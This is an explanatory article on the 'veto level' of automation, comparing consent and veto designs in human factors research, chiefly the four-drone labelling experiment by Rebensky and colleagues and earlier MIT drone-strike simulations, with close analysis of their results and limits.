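# The veto level of autonomy, where a machine acts and a human only reviews

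## What the veto level is

At the veto level of autonomy, a machine acts without waiting for approval, and a person can stop or reverse the act. At the neighbouring consent level, the machine prepares the same act, but it takes effect only when the person confirms it. Both terms belong to human factors research, the study of how people work with technical systems. Engineers have built both arrangements into aircraft cockpits, drone control stations, air defence systems and, more recently, software agents. The veto level saves human attention, so one operator can oversee more machines or decisions, but an error stands until someone reviews what the machine did.

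The levels differ in how a person and a machine share a task, such as labelling a soldier in a photograph taken by a surveillance drone over a desert town. *Teammates Instead of Tools* (Rebensky, Carmody and colleagues, 2022) simulated such a mission. Each participant supervised four drones, and the soldiers in the photographs were labelled on a map as friendly, enemy or neutral. At the end, the participant chose a road without enemies for a supply convoy. Each participant handled the photographs in four ways.

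Under manual handling, the drone takes the picture, and the event appears in a list of urgent items. The participant opens it, works out what the soldier is, picks a category from a menu and clicks to confirm. The event then moves to a list of solved items.

Under advice handling, the participant opens the event and finds a message such as "Stryker thinks this is an ENEMY", where Stryker is one of the drones. The participant still has to make every click, but can copy the drone's answer into the menu instead of judging the picture unaided.

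Under consent handling, the menu already shows the drone's category when the participant opens the event, so the participant doesn't have to choose it. The event stays in the urgent list until the participant has opened it and confirmed the category.

Under veto handling, the drone finds the soldier, labels the picture and confirms its own label, and the event goes straight to the solved list. The participant no longer has to open the event or confirm the label, so they have no required steps left. If they want to check the label, they can open the solved event, and they can change it by picking another category and clicking a button.

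The screen changes little between consent and veto. The message, the menu and the power to change the label stay the same, but the default changes. Under consent, a photograph that the participant ignores has no confirmed label, and its place in the urgent list shows this. Under veto, an ignored photograph has a confirmed label, and only a small "reviewed" marker distinguishes events that a person has opened from those that nobody has.

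### Two designs under one word

Researchers usually place such arrangements on the ten-level scale in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), an MIT report on the remote control of underwater vehicles. At level 1 the human does the whole job, except that the computer may implement it. At levels 2 to 4 the computer offers options, recommends one or selects one, but the human can still do something else. At level 8 the computer does the job and reports only on request, and at level 9 it reports only what it chooses to. At level 10 it also decides whether to do the job.

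The veto level is in the middle of the scale, where the exact wording matters. *Human control of AI systems* (Tsamados, Floridi and Taddeo, 2024) reprints the 1978 wording. *Adaptive Automation* (Inagaki, 2003) gives a simplified version that Sheridan published in 1992.

| Level | Name | Wording of 1978 | Wording of 1992 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Consent level | "Computer selects an action and implements it if human approves" | "executes that suggestion if the human approves" |
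| 6 | Timed veto | "Computer selects an action, informs human in plenty of time to stop it" | "allows the human a restricted time to veto before automatic execution" |
| 7 | Act-then-inform | "Computer does the whole job and informs human what it did" | "executes automatically, then necessarily informs humans" |

The 1978 wording does not use the word "veto". The word appears at level 6 in the 1992 wording, where it means a window of time before the machine acts. The 1978 phrase "plenty of time" requires that the human be able to intervene, while the 1992 phrase "a restricted time" requires only that some interval exist. The 1992 wording therefore covers a system whose window is too short for a person to notice and understand the event, though in practice such a system works much like level 7.

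Rebensky and colleagues use "veto" differently. Their table of the scale uses the 1992 wording, which puts "veto" at level 6, but they assign their veto condition to level 7. Level 7 is correct, because the drone confirms the label first and the participant can only change it afterwards. "Veto level" is therefore best used as an umbrella term for two designs, timed veto and act-then-inform.

A reviewer who spots an error during a timed veto window can prevent the act, while an equally alert reviewer under act-then-inform can only repair its effects. How much the repair helps depends on what the act was and what has happened since.

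The drone experiment's use of "veto" for a whole level probably comes from Dutch naval research. Rebensky and colleagues name a 2009 framework by Arciszewski and colleagues as one of their models, alongside the 1978 scale. *Triggering Adaptive Automation in Naval Command and Control*, by de Greef and Arciszewski, summarised that framework the same year. It concerns a warship's command centre, where crew and computer each work out what the nearby ships and aircraft are, and it has four steps. At ADVICE, the crew can press a key to see the machine's opinion. At CONSENT, the machine signals where its assessment differs from the crew's. At VETO, the machine takes over the task and alerts the crew to its actions so they can intervene. At SYSTEM, it takes over the task entirely and doesn't alert them.

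Both middle terms changed meaning between the naval definitions and the experiment. Under naval CONSENT, the crew does the work and the machine points out disagreements, whereas consent in the experiment is level 5, where the machine waits for confirmation. The naval definition of VETO doesn't specify whether the alert comes before or after the action, so it fits a timed veto and act-then-inform equally well.

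The ambiguity persists in recent work. *Designing by Degree* (van Tuijn, van Dijk and colleagues, 2026), from the Dutch research organisation TNO, proposes eight named levels, adapted from a NASA scale and tried out on the supervision of uncrewed boats. Level 5 gives the human some time to veto before the machine executes an option. Level 7, called "Mission delegation with veto", allows an override only after execution has begun. The paper also describes a mode of "human-approved execution" in which the machine acts on explicit approval or when a visible countdown runs out. The countdown is a timed veto despite the mode's name, because the machine will act even if the operator was looking elsewhere and never approved.

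Aviation has an older pair of terms. Charles Billings, who studied cockpit automation at NASA, distinguished management by consent, where the automation acts only once the pilot agrees, from management by exception, where it acts unless the pilot intervenes. Drone researchers later adopted both terms. "Management by exception" makes the default clear but, like "veto", conveys little about timing.

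### A veto over a label and a veto over a strike

Timing only partly defines the veto level, because the machine's act can be anything from filling in a field to firing a weapon. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) divided what a machine might do for a person into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do and carrying out the decision. A designer can automate each function to a different level.

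Inagaki uses the collision-avoidance system in airliners as an example and places it at level 4. When two aircraft come too close, the system picks a manoeuvre and announces it ("climb, climb, climb"), and the pilots are supposed to begin it within five seconds. The system gathers the data, analyses them and selects an action, but it cannot move the aircraft, and pilots who are certain that the advice is wrong may disregard it.

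It is sometimes safer for a machine to act without waiting for human approval. Inagaki gives the example of the Boeing 757 that crashed near Cali, Colombia, in 1995. The pilots reacted at once to a warning that they were close to the ground, but they did not retract the speed brakes they had extended earlier for the descent. Inagaki argues that automatic retraction could have avoided the crash. He finds it hard to imagine a pilot who wants full thrust and speed brakes together, so retracting the brakes automatically would have served the pilots' own intention.

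In the drone experiment, the photograph passes through the same four functions. The drones gather information in every condition, including the manual one, which Rebensky and colleagues classify as level 1, although level 1 strictly means no assistance. The conditions differ in who labels the picture, which is the analysis function. The participant always chooses the road, so the experiment tests a veto over a label. A wrong label harms nobody until someone uses it to choose a road, so a participant who corrects it before then prevents the harm, even though the machine has already acted.

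If level 7 covers the whole chain, the drone labels the soldier an enemy, fires, and then informs the operator. The operator can still change the label, but that only improves the record. Only a timed veto, with a window long enough to look at the photograph, would give the operator a chance to save the soldier. The statement "the human can override the system" is true of both designs, but it is almost uninformative unless it specifies which function the override covers.

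Rebensky and colleagues report that Parasuraman and colleagues drew a design rule from such considerations, that high levels of automation can suit gathering and analysing information, but deciding and acting call for lower levels when the risks are high. Van Tuijn and colleagues arrive at a similar pattern for naval surveillance, in which the machine gathers and interprets information on its own and proposes ranked actions. Before a safety-critical action, it waits for approval or for the end of the countdown. It carries out routine manoeuvres at once, but the operator can override them "where physically feasible". This pattern has little support so far. Two naval experts evaluated the first interfaces, two more evaluated the mixed one, and the paper gives the status of its worked example as "concept".

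The rule also has a weak point, because it assumes that the later, human-controlled step will catch errors in the earlier automated one. If a drone marks an enemy soldier as friendly, the road past him looks safe, and the participant who sends the convoy down it decides freely but on false information. Van Tuijn and colleagues list this among the disadvantages of their own design, noting that heavy automation in early steps can lead to over-reliance or late intervention in later ones. The line between the functions is also blurred. Inagaki treats a diagnosis of "what is going on" as a kind of decision, so labelling a soldier could count as analysis or as decision. For review, whether anyone will look at the photograph again before acting on it matters more than how the labelling is classified.

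### Errors of the machine and habits of the reviewer

A machine that finds and labels things can fail in two ways, and a reviewer with a veto can correct only one of them. The first is a mislabel, where the machine finds an event but classifies it wrongly, such as when the drone marks an enemy soldier as friendly. The event appears in the solved list with its photograph, so a reviewer who opens it can correct the label. The second is a missed target, where the machine never reports a real target. If the drone flies past the soldier without taking a picture, he won't appear in any list, so a participant who opened every event would still not find him. In the experiment, participants could catch missed targets only by watching the live camera feeds and taking pictures by hand.

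A person's power to veto depends on what the machine shows them, and machines sometimes withhold information by design. Inagaki describes airliners in which, if an engine catches fire during take-off, the fire bell stays silent until the aircraft has climbed to, say, 400 feet. There are good reasons for this, since the alarm would otherwise sound at the worst moment. But pilots who do not know that the bell has been suppressed cannot overrule the suppression.

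Complacency means checking an automated system less than its error rate and the stakes call for, so calling someone complacent requires evidence about the machine as well as the person. A participant who never opens the solved list is complacent if the drones err often enough to endanger the convoy, but ignoring the list would be reasonable if they hardly ever erred and little depended on the labels.

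Automation bias means accepting a machine's output instead of relying on one's own check, even when the available evidence contradicts it. A participant shows automation bias by opening the photograph, with a friendly uniform in plain view, and still leaving the label at "enemy". A complacent participant would not have opened the photograph. A display that prompts people to open more events may reduce complacency without helping reviewers who look at the evidence and still defer to the machine.

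Situation awareness is a person's current grasp of what is happening, what it means and what will happen next. For the drone operator, it includes knowing which roads have enemies on them and which drone is about to reach a new stretch. Operators who take little part in a task tend to lose this awareness. Tsamados and colleagues describe a vicious cycle in which skills fade, sensitivity to important signals drops, complacent habits form, and awareness declines further. The veto level removes the routine handling that kept the operator informed but still relies on the operator to notice exceptions.

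### The objection to a single number

Many researchers think that scales of this kind hide more than they show. In *Human control of AI systems*, Tsamados and colleagues note that there is no proper guidance on applying the ten levels to a particular setting, and that even the original authors now find them less relevant. Jamieson and Skraaning agree with fellow critic David Kaber that models of this kind may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, and so may make predictions that don't match real-life observations. Shneiderman (2020) objects to putting human control and computer autonomy at opposite ends of a single line, where more of one means less of the other. He treats the two as independent dimensions and argues that designers should seek high levels of both.

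*Autonomy and Interdependence in Human-Agent-Robot Teams* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2012) supports its objection with an experiment. Twenty-four students at Delft University of Technology played a computer game, each with a software agent as partner. The two players searched nine rooms for coloured blocks and delivered them in a set order, and neither could see the other. Each student played four versions. In the version with the least autonomy, the student directed the agent move by move. In the version with the most, the student told it once to achieve the goal, and it worked through the entire task alone. The researchers programmed the agent to make no mistakes, which ruled out misplaced trust in a faulty machine as an explanation for the results. During the game, the agent reported only that it had finished a task.

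As the agent became more autonomous, the students found it less of a burden but had more trouble telling what it was doing or would do next. With the most autonomous agent, the two players wasted effort by carrying blocks of the same colour, which rarely happened in the other versions. This agent also blocked the student's way into a room far more often. Five of the ten blocks that were lost in the experiment were lost in this version. The most autonomous version was not the fastest for 83 per cent of the students, though average completion times did not differ by a statistically significant amount.

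The experiment shows that a flawless agent can still be a poor partner when the person cannot follow what it is doing. It does not show that high autonomy must lead to poor coordination, because the numbers are modest and come from a simple game in which Johnson and colleagues deliberately left out nearly all communication between the players. The level of autonomy does not capture this problem, since it measures only how much the machine does alone and not what each side needs to know about the other.

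The objection is right about what the scale omits, but the scale can still be used to identify who must act for something to happen. Up to level 5, nothing takes effect until a human acts, whereas from level 6 upwards it takes effect if the human does nothing, whether from agreement, distraction or absence. One can tell which applies from a system's design, without any theory of how operators think, and it determines what happens to every error that nobody notices. Johnson and colleagues themselves drew on Sheridan and Verplank's levels to rank their four versions of the game.

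The level number does not indicate how likely a person is to use the power they have at that level. One level 7 system might show each new label at the top of the screen beside the photograph, and another might add a line to a log that the operator has to look for. Both inform the human after the act, but a wrong label would probably last much longer if it were only logged.

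## The four-drone experiment that compared veto with consent

Rebensky and colleagues tested how well people used the power to overrule a machine by having each participant run the drone mission four times, once at each level. Consent and veto had almost equal overall scores, and participants found both less demanding than manual or advice handling. But participants caught fewer of the machine's errors under veto, and the researchers concluded that consent was the best level. Error-catching was one of their main reasons for preferring consent to veto, but they reported no statistical test for that result.

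### Four missions of five minutes

The researchers recruited adults aged 18 to 40 through email, flyers and social media. Forty-nine people completed the study, and the analysis covers 41 of them, whose average age was 24. Just over half had no experience with drones, and 17 per cent had more than five hours of it.

Participants watched a slideshow of about ten minutes on the four levels, then practised handling 12 targets manually for three minutes. They did not practise reviewing a machine that confirmed its own labels. The researchers told them that the drones would be right about 90 per cent of the time in both finding and classifying targets. Each participant then completed four five-minute missions, with the levels in varying order, and filled in questionnaires after each one.

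The participant worked at two monitors. The right one showed live video from the four drones, and the left one showed a map next to an event manager with "urgent" and "solved" tabs. The map showed each drone's path in its own colour and the targets found so far. The drones steered themselves and avoided collisions, so the participant only had to watch, label and, at the end, choose a road.

Under veto, every reported soldier went straight to the solved tab, so the urgent tab stayed empty unless the participant put something there. An event counted as "reviewed" if the participant opened it, even if they did not change its label.

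A photograph the participant took manually appeared in the urgent tab as "User has found something". The machine offered no label for it at any level of autonomy, so even under veto the participant had to classify and confirm it.

Each mission contained four planted errors. The drones missed two targets and mislabelled two of those they found, except under manual handling, where they gave no labels. The researchers moved the errors from drone to drone between missions so that no drone looked consistently worse than the others. The drones found 24 of 26 targets and labelled 22 of those 24 correctly, so the researchers describe them as about 92 per cent reliable at both tasks. Elsewhere the paper lists 11 friendly soldiers, 10 enemies and 3 neutral targets per mission, a total of 24, but doesn't say whether this includes the two the drones missed.

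### Results at the four levels

The main score was the percentage of targets correctly identified by the end of the mission. Participants rated their workload on the NASA Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire on how demanding a task feels, and their distress on part of a stress questionnaire. After all four missions, they rated each level's effectiveness from 1 to 5.

| Measure | Manual | Advice | Consent | Veto |
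|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targets correct | 84.27% | 85.00% | 89.10% | 88.54% |
| Workload | 61.17 | 60.78 | 54.04 | 52.56 |
| Distress | 10.12 | 10.58 | 7.43 | 8.04 |
| Participants who chose a wrong road | 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Rated effectiveness | 3.7 | 3.3 | 4.1 | 3.7 |

Consent and veto both did significantly better than manual and advice on targets, workload and distress, and did not differ significantly from each other on any of the three. A small difference between them on these measures could easily go undetected in a study of this size, but a large one would probably have shown up.

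Advice helped surprisingly little. The drone supplied an answer for every soldier it found, yet participants scored about the same as with no answers. One of them wrote, "I still have to manually check the picture so it still feels like manual". Time pressure probably explains part of this. Participants had five minutes for 24 reported events, or 12.5 seconds each, and also had four video feeds to watch. An event still in the urgent tab at the end had no confirmed label, so it presumably counted against the participant. Consent saved the step of choosing a label, which would have helped people get through the list. Under veto, the list couldn't delay anyone because the machine had already confirmed everything it reported.

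The usual argument for veto is that it frees human attention. In this experiment, consent lowered workload by 7.1 points on a 100-point scale compared with manual handling, and veto lowered it by 8.6. Participants therefore got most of the reduction while still confirming every label, and the further 1.5 points from veto was not a statistically significant difference. With forty drones, confirming every label might become impossible and veto might save far more work, but the experiment tested only one level of task load, so it doesn't show when that would happen.

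### What the participants added to the machine's work

Under veto, the machine produces a full set of labels without help, so even a participant who did nothing would get a score. If the mission had 26 targets, that score would be 84.6 per cent, because the drones would find 24 targets and label 22 correctly. This figure and the other estimates in this part are calculated from the planted errors. The actual veto average of 88.54 per cent corresponds to 23.0 targets, so a typical participant improved the result by about one target when the machine had got four wrong.

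On the same basis, manual participants, who labelled every soldier themselves, got 21.9 targets right, and advice participants got 22.1. The manual participants did about as well as the machine would have alone, although they presumably made different errors. Consent participants got 23.2 right, a lead over veto participants of about one extra target every seven missions.

These estimates assume 26 targets per mission, but the published averages fit 24 better. The veto average is exactly what 850 correct targets out of 960 would give, and 960 is 40 missions of 24 targets. The manual and advice averages also match whole numbers of correct targets in 40 such missions, and the consent average matches a whole number in 39. With 26 targets per mission, no whole number of correct targets produces the manual, consent or veto average for any group of 38 to 41 people. The paper does not confirm this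 reconstruction. But a few missing scores would explain the counts of 39 and 40, and also why the degrees of freedom in the main statistical test imply 38 people instead of 41.

The base changes the estimate of what the human contributed:

| Targets counted in the score | Machine alone | Average change made by veto participants |
|---|---|---|
| 26, including the two missed | 22 of 26 (84.6%) | 1.0 more correct |
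| 24, including the two missed | 20 of 24 (83.3%) | 1.25 more correct |
| 24, only those the drones reported | 22 of 24 (91.7%) | 0.75 fewer correct |

If the score covered only the soldiers whom the drones reported, participants would have made the labels less accurate on average, by changing correct ones to wrong ones. That seems unlikely because nobody had to change a label, though the paper doesn't rule it out. Under either of the other ways of counting, participants corrected a net quarter to a third of the machine's errors. They left most of its errors in place, although they had been told roughly how often it would be wrong.

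An overall score can hide poor reviewing. Veto scored 88.54 per cent mainly because the machine was right most of the time, and a better machine would have raised the score even if participants had stopped reviewing. To judge how well participants reviewed, one has to look at the planted errors.

### Errors left on the map

Rebensky and colleagues counted how many mislabels participants corrected and how many missed targets they found. The share of mislabels left uncorrected rose with each step in autonomy, from advice to consent to veto. Participants found more missed targets under advice and consent than under manual handling, and the fewest under veto.

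The ranking of the conditions by mislabels makes sense given the interface. Under advice, participants could hardly choose a label without looking at the soldier. Under consent, they could confirm the drone's label without much thought, and under veto, they didn't have to open the photograph.

The results for missed targets are harder to explain. Participants could find these targets only by watching the video, and veto left them at least as much time for this as consent did. If only spare time mattered, they should have found the most missed targets under veto. Under manual handling, by contrast, labelling may have kept them from watching the video.

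The paper reports no statistical test for either result. The ordering may well be real, but the paper doesn't show how easily it could have arisen by chance. Each mission had only two mislabels and two missed targets, so the 41 participants had at most 82 chances at each level to correct a mislabel, and a few inattentive people could shift the percentages noticeably.

The paper also doesn't report how often participants opened solved events, even though the interface marked each event they had reviewed. Rebensky and colleagues mention both complacency and automation bias as explanations, but a count of uncorrected mislabels can't distinguish between the two. Doing so would require the review rate (the share of events that participants opened) and the catch rate (the share of errors in those opened events that they recognised).

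The choice of road provides even weaker evidence. The paper reports no test here either, and only one person chose a wrong road under consent, compared with two under veto. Even the largest gap, four wrong choices under manual handling against none under advice, would not be statistically significant. An exact test for paired results gives a probability of 0.125 for a gap at least that large if the two levels were equal (arithmetic).

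The road task was probably too easy to reveal much about reviewing. One road had no enemies, and the ten enemies stood along the others. If each drone covered one road, a dangerous road had about three enemies. Marking one as friendly would leave two on the map, so the road would still look dangerous. A participant could choose correctly without fixing either mislabel, and 39 of the 41 chose correctly under veto.

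This makes it less clear that participants were complacent. The researchers told them that the goal was to scout for enemies and find a clear road. Someone who saw several enemies on three roads and none on the fourth could already choose a road, and had little reason to check 24 photographs. The error rate was about one in ten, but a single wrong label mattered little. A commander who later used the same map to direct fire would have much more reason to care about the uncorrected labels.

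### More time to monitor, fewer errors caught

Most participants said veto helped them "scan and monitor" the drones, and that the slower pace gave them more time to catch wrong labels. Yet they caught fewer wrong labels under veto than under advice or consent, and found fewer missed targets than at any other level. Rebensky and colleagues note the contradiction and suggest participants became too trusting.

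Participants were probably right that they had more time under veto, since it had the lowest workload score, but they were wrong about how they used that time. The solved tab listed correct and incorrect labels in the same way, and nothing on the screen showed which two needed attention. Someone could watch the video feeds for the whole mission, feel well informed and never open the photographs that the drones had mislabelled. Operators' reports that they can monitor a system are therefore poor evidence that they are correcting it.

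One participant, by contrast, said that veto "felt rushed" because they needed to go back and confirm. Veto offers little relief to someone this careful. They still inspect every photograph, as under consent, but only after the label has gone onto the map and without a list that empties as they work. Another participant liked veto least because it left them "just reviewing", and a third would rather have confirmed the labels before the drone did. The researchers suggest that losing this control while remaining responsible for the result could explain why distress was slightly higher under veto than under consent. That is possible, but the difference was not significant and may be due to chance.

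The trust measurements don't establish whether participants trusted the machine too much. Ratings of trust on a ten-point scale did not differ significantly between levels. The researchers also counted photographs that participants took by hand, treating them as a sign of distrust, as when a driver takes over from an automated car. Participants took the most under advice and the next most under consent. A joint test of the ratings and photographs gave a p-value of 0.06, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. The photographs alone gave 0.039, but that result deserves caution because the joint test was not significant.

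Photographs taken by hand are also an ambiguous measure of trust. They take time, so a busy participant may take few while trusting the machine very little. They were also the only way to recover a missed target, so taking many could reflect careful work as much as distrust. Under veto, participants took fewer photographs by hand and found fewer missed targets than under advice or consent. Together, these results suggest that people put less effort into searching when the machine handled both finding and labelling.

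### Is consent really the best level?

In their discussion, Rebensky and colleagues write that consent gave the best results for correct targets, missed targets found, mislabels corrected and routes. Their results contradict this on two points. Participants left fewer mislabels uncorrected under advice than under consent, and one person chose a wrong road under consent, while nobody did under advice. Consent had the best overall score, the lowest distress and the highest effectiveness rating, but veto had the lowest workload.

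So advice, which participants rated least effective, may have been the best level for catching the machine's mislabels. The requirement to choose a label could explain this, as could the wording of the messages. Under advice, the message stated what a drone "thinks" a soldier is, whereas under consent and veto it stated what the drone had "marked". The researchers suggest that "thinks" encouraged doubt. Many participants wrote that they second-guessed themselves when a drone gave wrong advice. They also described consent as quicker and more accurate, although the drones were equally reliable at every level. A preselected label may have made the machine's errors easier to overlook, which would make the machine seem better than it was.

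Rebensky and colleagues suggest that consent may suit surveillance and advice may suit missile strikes. When one wrong label can kill someone, having people judge each case for themselves may be worth the extra work and a lower overall score. The experiment didn't include a strike, so it didn't directly test this idea.

The comparison between consent and veto is cleaner, because the main difference between them was whether the participant had to confirm the label. The evidence favoring consent is an untested difference in error-catching, one wrong road and some small differences in ratings. The gap in rated effectiveness, 4.1 against 3.7, was not significant either. These results are compatible with a real benefit of consent but don't establish one, though the researchers point to similar findings in earlier drone simulations by Ruff and colleagues.

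A better argument for consent in this mission is that participants could confirm every label and still feel nearly all of the reduction in workload that they felt under veto. If a required check adds almost no work, weak evidence that it catches more errors is enough to justify keeping it. This argument does not carry over to systems that produce thousands of decisions an hour, where a required check might add a great deal of work or become a formality.

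### People and conditions outside the analysis

The researchers excluded eight of the 49 people who completed the study. Two had limited English, which could have affected their answers. For the other six, the average trust score or the average number of photographs taken by hand was at least two standard deviations from the mean.

Removing outliers is common practice, but these exclusions could affect the comparison of veto with consent. People who trust a machine far more than others do may leave its labels unchecked, while those who take far more photographs may be the most vigilant in searching for missed targets. The paper doesn't give the number removed at each end, so the direction of any bias is unknown. An organisation that gives operators a veto would have both kinds of people among them, and the least vigilant could account for a large share of the uncorrected errors.

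The order of the missions may also have affected the results. Rebensky and colleagues describe the orders as counterbalanced and rotating, which may mean that everyone followed the same cycle from different starting points. If so, most participants reached veto directly after spending five minutes under consent confirming labels that were nearly always right, and their behaviour under veto would partly reflect that experience. Fully mixed orders would spread such effects more evenly.

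Most participants were novices, and experience might improve their reviewing. PsyPost's article *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms* describes research in which experienced pilots could tell reliable drones from unreliable ones. A reviewer with this skill could concentrate on the labels most likely to be wrong, but would still have to open the photographs to check them. The skill would also have helped less in the four-drone missions, because the researchers deliberately spread the errors across the drones.

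A five-minute mission also can't show how reviewing changes over a long shift. Participants probably checked more because they knew that researchers were observing them and knew the approximate error rate. But they had never practised reviewing under veto and might have developed a better routine with time. These influences work in opposite directions, so the result can't be treated as simply a best or worst case for veto.

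### Later work by the group and others

Two follow-ups appear to reuse data from the same missions. Ficke (2023), in *The Examination of Factors that Influence Trust in a Multi-Agent Team Context*, analysed 188 missions by 47 people from an earlier study with the same four levels. Removing only the two people with limited English would leave 47, so her analysis probably kept the six outliers. Consent and veto were both associated with better mission performance, as in the original paper, so excluding the outliers probably didn't create that result.

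Ficke found that advice, consent and higher workload were associated with significantly lower trust, whereas the original comparison of trust ratings showed no significant effect of the level of autonomy. Her regression included other factors, such as a person's general tendency to trust technology, which may have made the differences easier to detect. However, each person contributed four of the 188 missions, so an analysis that treated the missions as independent would overstate the certainty of its results.

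If the pattern is real, trust fell at the two levels where people had to look at each of the machine's labels. Manual handling had no labels to disagree with, and under veto people could leave the labels unopened. Higher trust under veto would then not show that the trust was warranted, because participants may have trusted the machine more after seeing fewer of its errors.

Carmody, Ficke and colleagues (2022), in *A Qualitative Analysis of Trust Dynamics in Human-Agent Teams (HATs)*, examined how trust changed as people moved from one level to the next. Trust rose most between advice and consent, and it also rose between veto and manual handling. In their explanations, participants most often mentioned false alarms and errors they thought the machine had made, which supports the idea that visible errors shape trust. The rise from veto to manual is harder to reconcile with high trust under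 veto, unless participants felt more comfortable with the drones once they were doing the labelling themselves again. Neither follow-up provides new evidence on whether people catch fewer errors under veto, since both deal with trust or overall performance.

Summaries of the original experiment emphasise different results. The Gaming Research Integration for Learning Lab, an Air Force group that developed the simulator with the researchers, reports better performance at higher levels of autonomy but adds that they "can lead to automation complacency". *Assuring trustworthiness of autonomous systems as intelligent and ethical teammates*, the editorial for the journal issue in which the paper appeared, also reports better performance under consent and veto, and no significant difference in trust. It leaves out the uncorrected errors, so a reader could conclude that veto was as good as consent.

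The group's later research turned to trust. *Measuring Trust in a Simulated Human Agent Team Task* describes a search-and-rescue simulation where one person works with two subteams of software agents to deal with enemies, explosives and trapped civilians. It measures trust in single agents, in subteams and in the whole team. Robbins-Roth, Carmody and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Human-Agent Teaming*, studied how people respond when an agent breaks their trust, and identified blame and changes in performance among the main themes. This work could help explain why people stop relying on a machine after noticing an error, but under veto many errors go unnoticed.

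Other studies partly support these findings. *Levels of shared autonomy in brain-robot interfaces*, a 2026 study of robots that people direct through brain signals, found lower workload under full automation than under manual or shared control. Manual and shared control did not differ significantly, whereas in the drone missions consent already brought most of the reduction in workload. The work that a required human step adds evidently depends on the task, and clicking to confirm a label is a very small step. In a master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology, Andersson and Othman (2026) ran a related experiment, though not a replication, that varied the automation of a ground vehicle in a team with a human and a drone. *From testbeds to high-stakes work*, a 2026 review of human-AI teaming, concludes that more autonomy is "not uniformly beneficial or harmful" and that results depend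 on how people and machines share control.

Nobody appears to have published a direct replication as of October 2026. A useful one would keep the full range of participants, plant more errors in longer missions and record every photograph that people open. It would also need to let a single wrong label change the final decision, so that participants had a clear reason to review.

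## Earlier drone simulations where the machine acted unless stopped

Two simulations that preceded the 2022 four-drone experiment conflict less than they seem to. Ruff, Narayanan and Draper (2002) found that operators did best when the machine waited for their consent. *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies* (Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan, 2005), from MIT, found that operators did best on several measures when the machine fired its weapons unless they stopped it. But the MIT experiment had no consent condition, and its main score gave little weight to the worst error an operator could make.

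### The result in favour of consent

Ruff and colleagues had one person control up to four simulated aircraft in a target-acquisition task. They varied the reliability of the decision aid and compared manual control, management by consent and management by exception. In this experiment, management by exception meant that the machine acted unless the person vetoed the action within a set time.

*Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems* (Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues, 2016) reports that management by consent, where the machine acts only if the operator approves, had clear performance advantages over both manual control and management by exception, where it acts unless stopped. *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* (Cummings, Bruni and colleagues, 2007), a review of drone research, adds that consent brought the best ratings of situation awareness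 and the most trust. With a less reliable system, trust fell as the number of aircraft grew, but it improved when the operator actively helped plan and carry out decisions.

It is unclear whether the advantage held up in a second experiment, which Ruff and colleagues published in 2004. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues, including Mitchell, cite it as further support for consent. But Cummings and Mitchell write in *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* that it found no difference.

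Cummings and Mitchell also object that Ruff and colleagues applied one level of automation to the whole job, from flying and navigation to the use of sensors and weapons, so the comparison can't show which function benefited from consent. For example, approving routes might help operators track where each aircraft is going, while approving every small flight correction might only distract them.

### Four armed drones and a 30-second veto

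In the MIT experiment, each participant supervised four drones on a mission to destroy enemy air defences. The drones flew themselves along planned routes. Each target had a ten-second window for arming the weapon, then a twenty-second window for firing it. A drone that didn't fire in time missed the target. Each session lasted 30 minutes and had 19 targets.

The plan kept changing as new targets and threats appeared and system failures forced drones to return to base. Every participant completed one quiet session with seven such changes and one busy session with 13, sometimes two or three in a minute.

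Twelve people took part, nine of whom were current Air Force officers or in an officer training programme. They trained for 90 to 120 minutes. Each person used only one form of computer support, so each form had three users.

| Support | Level on the 1978 scale | What the computer did | Result if the operator did nothing at a target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 1 | Listed times and targets in a table | The drone circled without firing |
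| Timeline ("passive") | 2 | Showed the same information as coloured timelines | The drone circled without firing |
| Recommendation ("active") | 4 | Marked busy periods on the timelines and suggested postponing targets | The drone circled without firing |
| Timed veto ("super active") | 6 | Armed and fired automatically | The drone destroyed the target |

Sometimes commanders withdrew a target after the mission began. The participant heard an alert and saw a red message in a chat window, but the target stayed in the drone's plan. Under the timed veto, a box appeared beside the drone's timeline up to 30 seconds before arming, and again before firing. The box showed the target, the action and a countdown.

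To stop the strike, the participant had to read the chat message, work out which drone was heading for the target, and cancel before the weapon fired. They could cancel by pressing the veto in the box or deleting the target from the drone's route. If they missed the message and did nothing, the drone would destroy the target under the timed veto but not in the other three conditions.

### Better averages under the timed veto

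Mitchell and colleagues combined destroyed targets, completed damage assessments and penalties into a score of up to 1,000. They also measured wait time, or how long a drone needed attention before receiving it.

| Measure | Best support | Worst support | p-value for the effect of support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score | Timed veto | Recommendation | 0.076 |
| Total wait time | Timed veto | Recommendation | 0.018 |
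| Situation awareness | Timed veto | Recommendation | 0.112 |
| Spare attention | Timeline | Manual | 0.002 |
| Withdrawn targets destroyed | Timeline and recommendation | Manual and timed veto | 0.878 |

The lead in the overall score is weaker than it looks from the ranking, because the type of support had no significant effect at the usual 0.05 threshold. In the busy session, the timed veto scored significantly higher than the recommendation level, but not higher than manual control or the timeline. In the quiet session, the four did not differ significantly.

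Some of the advantage in wait time follows from the design. A drone accumulated wait time if it was in position but had not begun arming when its window opened. The computer could arm it at once, while a person watching four drones often could not.

The awareness result has a similar problem. Observers rated participants partly on how long drones loitered at missed or withdrawn targets, but under the timed veto drones fired and moved on without help, so the rating partly reflects the computer's work. The two publications also describe the measure differently. Mitchell and colleagues say they abandoned the chat-window questions as a test of awareness and used the observers' ratings instead. Cummings and Mitchell report the same p-values but attribute them to the chat questions.

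Mitchell and colleagues estimated spare attention from how quickly participants answered questions in the chat window. Participants were about as slow under the timed veto as under manual control, so by this measure the veto freed little attention. The researchers suggest that people had to work harder to stay informed once they no longer carried out the strikes themselves.

### Eight strikes on withdrawn targets

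Participants destroyed eight withdrawn targets in total, one in the quiet sessions and seven in the busy ones. This difference was significant (p = 0.034), but the difference between types of support was not.

In their summary, Mitchell and colleagues write that more catastrophic events, in which a drone destroyed "a friendly target", occurred under management by exception. In the simulation, these were targets that commanders had removed from the orders, not friendly forces. The summary also omits that most of these strikes occurred under manual control.

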